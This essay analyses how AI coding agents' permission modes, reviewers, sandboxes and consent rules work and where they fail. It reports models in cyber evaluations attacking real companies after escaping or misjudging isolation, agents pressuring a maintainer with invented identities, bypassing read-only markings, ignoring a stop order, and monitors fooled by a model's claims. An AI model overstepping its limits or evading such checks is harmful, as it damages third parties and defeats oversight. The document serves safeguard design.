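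A safeguard can respond to danger without assuming anything about the user's motives. Claude Code refuses to start in bypass mode under the root account because even an honest user's mistake there could destroy the whole machine. If auto mode blocks a researcher's test of an unsupervised agent, the researcher can describe the disposable container the agent runs in, which is a fact about the environment. An objection based on the researcher's motives is much harder to resolve, because the model can't check anything the researcher says about them.

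Settings might still help an agent judge a user's purpose. If a user turned off logging and then asked the agent to copy customer records to a private account, the missing logs would make the request look worse. But most of the suspicion would come from the request itself, and the agent should refuse it even with logging on.

### How much bypass mode reveals

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a common setting can reveal. Suppose 2 per cent of users want the agent to take irreversible actions without asking. Half of them use bypass mode, and so do a quarter of all other users. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a user in bypass mode wants such actions is

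(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.25) = 0.010 / 0.255 ≈ 3.9%.

Out of 10,000 users, 200 want the agent to take irreversible actions without asking, and 100 of them are in bypass mode. Of the other 9,800 users, 2,450 are also in bypass mode. Being in bypass mode therefore doubles the probability that a user wants this, from 2 to about 4 per cent, but an agent that assumed it of everyone in that mode would still be wrong about roughly 96 per cent of them.

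The setting is weak evidence mainly because so many other people use it. Even if all 200 users who want such actions chose bypass mode, the probability would rise only to 7.5 per cent. If half of them chose it, the probability would pass 50 per cent only if no more than about 1 per cent of everyone else used the mode. The probability would also be higher, at 33 per cent, if 20 per cent of users wanted such actions. The share could well be that high among people who run agents in disposable containers, so the container may be more informative than the mode.

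The agent also has to consider how much time each mistake would waste. If it asks all 2,550 bypass users before it deletes something, and each question takes a minute, they lose about 43 hours in total. If it deletes without asking, and each unwanted deletion takes an hour to repair, the 2,450 users who didn't want the deletion lose 2,450 hours. If the agent is running overnight, a question could hold up its work until morning, so it might do better to keep a copy of the files or leave the deletion until somebody is there.

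The same arithmetic applies to treating bypass mode as a sign of bad intent. If the 2 per cent were people who meant harm, an agent that refused everyone in bypass mode would turn away 2,450 honest users to stop 100 dishonest ones. The other 100 dishonest users would be in another mode and would not be refused.

What a user writes can be much stronger evidence of what they want than the permission mode. Suppose that half of the 100 bypass users who want a certain deletion name it exactly, and that one in 1,000 of the other 2,450 names it by mistake. Then 52 or 53 users name the deletion and 50 of them want it, so the probability that a user who names it wants it is about 95 per cent.

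### What the companies tell their models to assume

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a business gives a model before the user's first message. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, when Claude receives no system prompt, it should assume it is probably talking to someone through Anthropic's programming interface and act as a good general collaborator for that audience. More generally, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context and choose the response that would be best across all of them, which is the reasoning behind the example of 10,000 users.

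When there is no system prompt, the user is more likely to be a developer than a member of the public. That doesn't show that the developer has agreed to anything, and they may have connected the model to a live database. Under separate guidance in the constitution, Claude should be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. Claude should also be careful about concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply to the case at hand.

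OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec requires agents to work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user or developer. This scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI adds that people may mind a side effect more when an agent causes it than when they cause it themselves. By this standard, choosing full access could be part of the agreement, but it would not settle which side effects the user accepts. Trębacz and colleagues similarly point out that under full access the computer no longer enforces any limits, but OpenAI has still trained the model to obey policy.

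These documents state what the companies want, but the models don't always comply. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the read-only marking more often than either of the other models Lim and Neo tested. It stopped once the project's instructions prohibited this, so an explicit project rule worked better for that model than its general training.

### How reviewers look for consent

The two companies' reviewer models apply more specific rules about what counts as agreement, and each rule costs users something.

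When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, including rules that allow all shell commands, interpreters such as Python, or package managers' run commands. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic reasons that people wrote these rules to avoid prompts in Manual mode, and that keeping them would hide the most dangerous commands from the reviewer. In effect, Anthropic treats a broad rule as evidence that the user disliked being asked, not as consent to everything the rule covers.

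Users who did mean their rule now have to wait for reviews and occasionally have a harmless command blocked. The safeguard also depends on Anthropic's list of risky rules, which Anthropic admits will always be incomplete. Before version 2.1.236, for example, Claude Code kept rules for its Monitor tool, which also runs shell commands, so a broad rule could let those commands run without review.

OpenAI leaves more of this work to the user. It advises people to allow precise commands instead of everything that starts with `python`, because broad rules "often erase the very boundary" the reviewer should guard. People who wrote a broad rule to save time may not replace it. OpenAI also calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so a user who turns it on hasn't agreed to anything new.

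Both companies also look for consent in what the user has said. To lift a block in auto mode, Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't specify which branch the agent may overwrite. An approval covers only one destructive action, unless the user says it is a standing permission.

Under this rule, "clean up old branches" authorises very little. A user who wants two branches deleted from the server has to say so and name them, which means longer instructions and sometimes an extra message. Users also need to know which detail is dangerous. A programmer usually will, but someone who asks an agent to "fix the website" may never have heard of a branch.

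The reviewer doesn't always apply the rule correctly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it accepted consent that covered only part of the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the reviewer took this to include a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

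Anthropic also tells the reviewer to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. That rule addresses the behaviour Lim and Neo saw in Kimi K3 but would rarely prevent it, because auto mode lets the agent edit most files in the working folder without review.

In auto mode, a limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", blocks matching actions that the default rules would allow. The limit holds until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. The gain from explicit limits can be large. Qu and colleagues ran 76 tasks in Claude Code with and without a paragraph on what the user had agreed to, and kept everything else the same.

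| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the paragraph | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers picked these 76 tasks by hand. When they varied the wording, the files and other features at random across the larger set, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. A written limit probably helps most when the request is ambiguous and the tempting mistake is easy to make.

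Stated limits have several drawbacks. The user has to think of them beforehand and remember to lift them, or a "don't push" from the morning can block a push that everybody wants in the afternoon. The harness may also drop a limit when it condenses the conversation. If nothing outside the agent enforces the limit, the agent may ignore it. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

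Enforcing a broad limit also takes judgement. Yan built a program in which a language model sorts tools by their consequences, such as deleting or spending, and then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have covered and stopped 4 per cent of the others. When uncertain cases went to the user, the share of covered tools it missed fell to 11 per cent, but the share of other tools it stopped rose to 7 per cent. A deny rule for one exact command avoids this problem, but it covers only that command.

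Codex's reviewer requires more evidence of consent as the risk of an action rises. According to OpenAI, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs enough authorisation from the user and must not match any rule against it, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. Under at least one version of the reviewer's instructions, a request for the exact action or file counts as strong authorisation, but a vague statement of what the user wants can't override concerns about leaked data or damage to the system.

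A sliding scale lets routine work through without requiring users to spell everything out. But the reviewer can misjudge either the risk of an action or whether the user agreed to it. If it rates the deletion of a shared database as medium risk, it may never check whether the user agreed. Users with a legitimate reason for a critical action also have to carry it out some other way.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that learns to predict what a user would permit from that user's past decisions and those of similar people. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4 per cent accurate. For users with no history, accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and one to four earlier decisions improved that by 10.8 per cent.

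It is hard to tell from those figures how much protection the system provides. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, so a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right 93 per cent of the time and stopped nothing. The useful measure is how many of the refusals the system predicts. A predictor trained on past clicks would also repeat any carelessness in them. If users had approved prompts without reading them, it would go on approving the same things.

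The accompanying user study found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made mistakes. A stored approval therefore reflects how much the user trusted the agent when they gave it, and a system that relies on it should prompt the user again after the agent makes a mistake.

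## Can the trigger signal be trusted?

Claude Code refuses to run in bypass mode as root unless it detects a sandbox. If it detected a sandbox that wasn't there, it would drop the refusal on a machine that needed it, even though the code behind the refusal worked correctly. Every safeguard that depends on a setting has this weakness. Somebody who wants a looser rule can forge the signal, a tool's description can be wrong, and a user's instruction can drop out of the record. A signal can also simply be false, and in 2026 that mistake gave AI models under test a route into the systems of real companies.

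### Settings that arrive with a project

A programmer who downloads a project usually downloads its settings files too. This lets a team share the same rules, but a stranger may have written part of the configuration that should protect the user from the stranger's code.

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, and now ignores the project's settings until they answer. Before Anthropic fixed the three flaws reported by January 2026, code could run before the user answered. In the most direct case, a developer opened a project only to review a proposed change, and a command from the project's settings ran during startup. Anthropic advises people who build similar products to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. According to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, Codex may similarly start in read-only mode until the user says the folder can be trusted.

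A user may trust a project enough to open it without agreeing to let an agent work on it unreviewed. If a project file could select bypass mode, a hostile author could use it to remove the prompts most likely to expose the attack. If it could select auto mode, the project's author would decide that a model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. This is presumably why Claude Code ignores both settings when they appear in a project's files, though Anthropic gives the danger from downloaded settings as its reason only for cloud sessions.

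This protection has gaps. As of November 2026, a project file can still select the mode that accepts edits automatically, which lets the agent change, move and delete files in the working folder without asking. A project's choice of mode also overrides the one in the user's own settings file. If a project selects auto mode, Claude Code ignores the value but then uses its built-in default instead of the user's preference. For interactive terminal sessions, that default is now auto mode, so by the documented rule, someone who had chosen Manual mode for every session would still start in auto mode. The status bar shows the mode, but a person who chose a default months ago has little reason to check it. An option given at launch overrides all of these files.

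Some of the most dangerous relaxations are harder to enable from within a project. For example, the variable that turns off the prompt for critical deletions has no effect in a settings file. The agent also can't easily expand what is trusted, since auto mode's reviewer doesn't treat a remote repository as trusted if the agent adds or redirects it during the session.

### Tools that describe themselves

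When a connector's action is labeled both "destructive" and "read-only", Codex treats it as destructive. This is the right choice, because a false "destructive" label only adds an unnecessary approval, while a false "read-only" label could lead to lost data. A "destructive" label is good evidence that an action is dangerous, but a careless developer may forget it and a malicious one will leave it off, so its absence is poor evidence that the action is safe.

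An accurate description can also go out of date. According to Anthropic, users can inspect a tool installed on their own machine and keep it at one version, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises users to treat all others as untrusted and to try them first on fake data, somewhere a malicious tool can't do much damage. Such a trial is useful, but it can't detect changes made to the tool later.

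Checking whether a tool's description has changed won't always reveal a change in its behavior. Kim and Kang tested two versions of DBHub, a connector for databases, in its read-only mode. In all five comparisons, the older version changed the database and the newer one rejected the same call. Two versions of a connector for Git, the version control program, also handled one call differently, although their relevant descriptions were the same. A harness that compared only the descriptions would have missed the change.

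Their gateway also fixes, at the moment the model writes a call, which versions of the tool may carry it out. If *A*(*t*) is the set of permitted versions at time *t*, the rule is

*A*(*t*₂) ⊆ *A*(*t*₁) ⊆ *A*(0) whenever *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁.

The set can shrink, for example when an operator withdraws a version, but it can't grow. A version that reviewers approve later can handle new calls, but an old call has to be written again before that version can run it, and approved again if the system requires approval. A job that waits overnight for permission may therefore need a second request if the service is updated in the meantime. Somebody also has to describe each tool's effects in a form that software can check. Kim and Kang wrote four such profiles covering 32 official releases, of which 29 needed no extra work and three needed closer review.

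Similarly, Claude Code treats some of its own reviews as invalid if circumstances change. If the user changes the permission mode during a review, the harness discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have required it. If an extension alters an action after the server has reviewed it, the harness can deny the action because the verdict applied to the original version.

### Limits that drop out of a conversation

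A limit stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", can disappear when the harness condenses a long session. According to Anthropic, auto mode's reviewer finds such limits by rereading the conversation at every check. If the limit is no longer there, the reviewer allows an ordinary push, as it would if nobody had set the limit.

Approvals stated in conversation can disappear in the same way, but this does less harm than losing a prohibition, which could let the agent publish unfinished work. If the harness loses the message in which the user approved a force push to a particular branch, the reviewer goes back to blocking it and the user has to repeat the approval.

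A stored deny rule avoids this problem, but the agent can sometimes write a command in a form the rule doesn't cover. Many limits also can't be written as deny rules. For example, "Wait until I've reviewed it" depends on an event that no command pattern can describe. An ask rule on `git push` works better here, because Claude Code prompts the user at each push and the user knows whether the review has happened.

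Another option is to write the limit in the project's CLAUDE.md file, which the reviewer also receives, so the reviewer should still see the limit after the harness condenses the session. A model still has to interpret it, though. For an action that would be damaging and permanent, such as publishing to a public repository, a deny rule is worth writing.

### Evaluations that were wrongly thought isolated

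Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The testers switch off the filters that normally stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, because the filters would hide what it can do. This is reasonable if the model can reach only the machines in the exercise.

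Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that some of the company's models had been able to reach the internet from test environments built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither company knew. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It later reported a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that it had missed in its first search.

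| Model | Runs | Harm outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took login details and user data from a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
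| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems |

Several other safeguards had been left out because the environment was believed to be sealed. The filters were off, the prompts didn't specify which systems were out of bounds, and nothing intervened during the runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment when it needed several layers of defence.

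Anthropic also generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished, and sampling is a poor way to catch a rare fault. The first search found six harmful runs. If a company reviews a random 1 per cent of transcripts and recognises every problem it sees, it has about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of catching at least one of the six. Reviewing 10 per cent raises the chance only to 47 per cent. A single attempt to open an outside web page from the test machine would probably have exposed the fault before the first run.

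The false signal lasted for months. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The January incident strengthens the criticism, because Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

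### How much the false signal explains

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. On that account, Claude attacked real companies because it had been led to think they were fake. Anthropic has since withdrawn part of this explanation, saying it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't change its behaviour much. It stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7's reasoning had correctly identified its target as a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the test machine could reach it, which is the same mistake as treating access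 as consent. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An accurate description of the setting would therefore have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

A false signal can also mislead an agent's monitor. Anthropic tested whether several monitors would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated, which should have prompted an investigation. A monitor is much harder to mislead in this way if its information about the environment doesn't come from the agent.

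### The same fault at other companies

Meta disclosed its own incident in early August. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, which relays BBC reporting, one of Meta's models broke into another organisation's systems during a test that Irregular ran. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by the tester that let the model connect to the internet, and promised a fuller report.

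*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes Irregular as calling the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The firm declined to say whether other clients were affected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 September that Google was also affected. Irregular says it told all four companies in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. The companies disclosed this separately, with Google last.

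Four companies had the same false signal because they had the same supplier. Comparing their information about the environment might not have revealed the error, since it all came from that supplier. The delay between disclosures also matters, because a company that uses a shared test environment can't correct its own assumptions until it hears that another company's have failed.

### When the setting is known and the judgement is old

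The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters. The trigger signal was accurate, but agents still acted against real people and organisations.

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

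AISI's explanation is that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A rule such as "internet access is acceptable in this test" depends on what the agent can do as well as on the setting, and agents had become more capable while the setting stayed the same. In some runs, an error in the prompt had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

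These figures don't establish a general rate. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about a fifth, involved unauthorised actions, but most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. Later agents also reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. The agents had been told to attack a simulated target, and they ran without filters that customers can't normally turn off. Anthropic called the tests "not representative" of its production models, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

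The case is more informative about sandboxes. AISI's sandbox worked, in that no agent broke out of it or attacked AISI's internal systems. But it didn't protect strangers on the internet, because it allowed internet access. A developer who runs a coding agent in a sandbox with open network access has the same setup, although with filters on and a far less provocative task. The sandbox is a reason for that developer to worry less about their own files, but not to review what the agent sends out less carefully.

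AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access in a test, and it is building network controls that allow only what the test needs. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. On 28 July, it had to rely on its general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving a test machine.

### When a check can't decide

A check may also get no usable signal. It fails closed if it then stops the action, and fails open if it lets the action run. The products do both, depending on the check.

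| What the check can't establish | What happens | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's verdict, because the review failed or timed out | The action doesn't run | Codex |
| Where a network address leads, because the lookup failed | The network proxy blocks the connection | Codex |
| What a forced delete would remove, because the command doesn't name the folder | The reviewer blocks it until the agent gives the exact path | Claude Code, auto mode |
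| Whether a confusing command hides the deletion of a critical directory | The harness asks the user or denies the command | Claude Code |
| Whether a subagent's work was safe, because the reviewer is unavailable | The report arrives with a note to verify the work | Claude Code |
| Whether a repository is public | The reviewer applies its other rules | Claude Code, auto mode |

The strongest argument for failing closed is that an attacker who can make a check fail can switch it off if it fails open, but can only stop the work if it fails closed. Stopping is usually the smaller loss when the action hasn't happened yet. The subagent's report arrives after the work is done, so withholding it would only hide what happened, and it makes sense to let the report through with a warning.

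Failing closed can be very disruptive when the fault persists. Anthropic notes that on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells its models, reviews can keep failing until the customer's account has access to the reviewer's model. A developer whose harmless commands are refused all morning may well switch to bypass mode, which has no reviewer. The design works best when the user can tell a broken check from a real objection and the agent can easily supply what is missing, as it can with the unnamed folder.

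The sandbox is the most worrying case. In May 2026, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code's default was to show a warning and run commands without it. Nobody sees that warning in an overnight run, and someone who had relaxed approvals because of the sandbox would then have neither protection. Administrators can make Claude Code fail instead, which is the better choice for unattended work.

### Stronger proof for a relaxation

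Two kinds of error are possible when a safeguard depends on isolation. The harness can keep prompting somebody who is in a sealed container, which wastes time, or it can stop prompting somebody who isn't. Let *q* be the probability that the environment really is isolated, *B* the benefit of relaxing the safeguard, and *L* the expected loss from relaxing it if the environment isn't isolated. Relaxing is worthwhile only if *B* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which means

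*q* > 1 − *B*/*L*.

When the possible loss is much larger than the convenience, a user should be nearly certain that an agent is isolated before relaxing a safeguard, but even a weak hint that it isn't can justify tightening one. As an invented example, suppose that dropping approval prompts saves 20 minutes in a session, but would lose 1,000 minutes on average if the agent were not isolated. The user should then be at least 98 per cent sure of the isolation before dropping the prompts. At 95 per cent, the expected loss would be 50 minutes, which is more than the 20 saved. If the prompts are already off, a doubt of just over 2 per cent is enough to justify restoring them. The threshold is lower when there is little to lose, as with an empty container.

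Claude Code follows this principle in one small case. On Windows, an administrator's settings may be stored in the registry, a system database. If Claude Code can't read the registry, it leaves the prompt for critical deletions on, even when the user has set the variable that turns it off, because the unread settings might prohibit turning it off.

Good proof also requires testing the environment itself. Anthropic wrote the evaluation prompts and Irregular built the machines, and a misunderstanding between them went unnoticed because each apparently relied on a description of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers must also confirm that the exercise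 can be solved as intended, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look outside the exercise for a solution.

Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The claim becomes false if someone misconfigures a machine, and the model then has to work out what else might be false. The instruction applies either way, so a model that finds an open connection should still not use it.

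Ordinary users can run smaller tests. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program inside the Codex sandbox, and on macOS it can list what the sandbox blocked. A developer could use it to check whether a program can read a file or contact a site that should be out of reach. A refusal proves only that the sandbox blocked that particular attempt, so the test should cover whatever the developer would most regret losing.

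Even a thorough test can go out of date during a run. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face started in an environment that was meant to be sealed and escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic has therefore added a classifier to its internal cyber evaluations that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It does this without waiting for proof that the isolation has failed, so a false alarm loses Anthropic one evaluation run.
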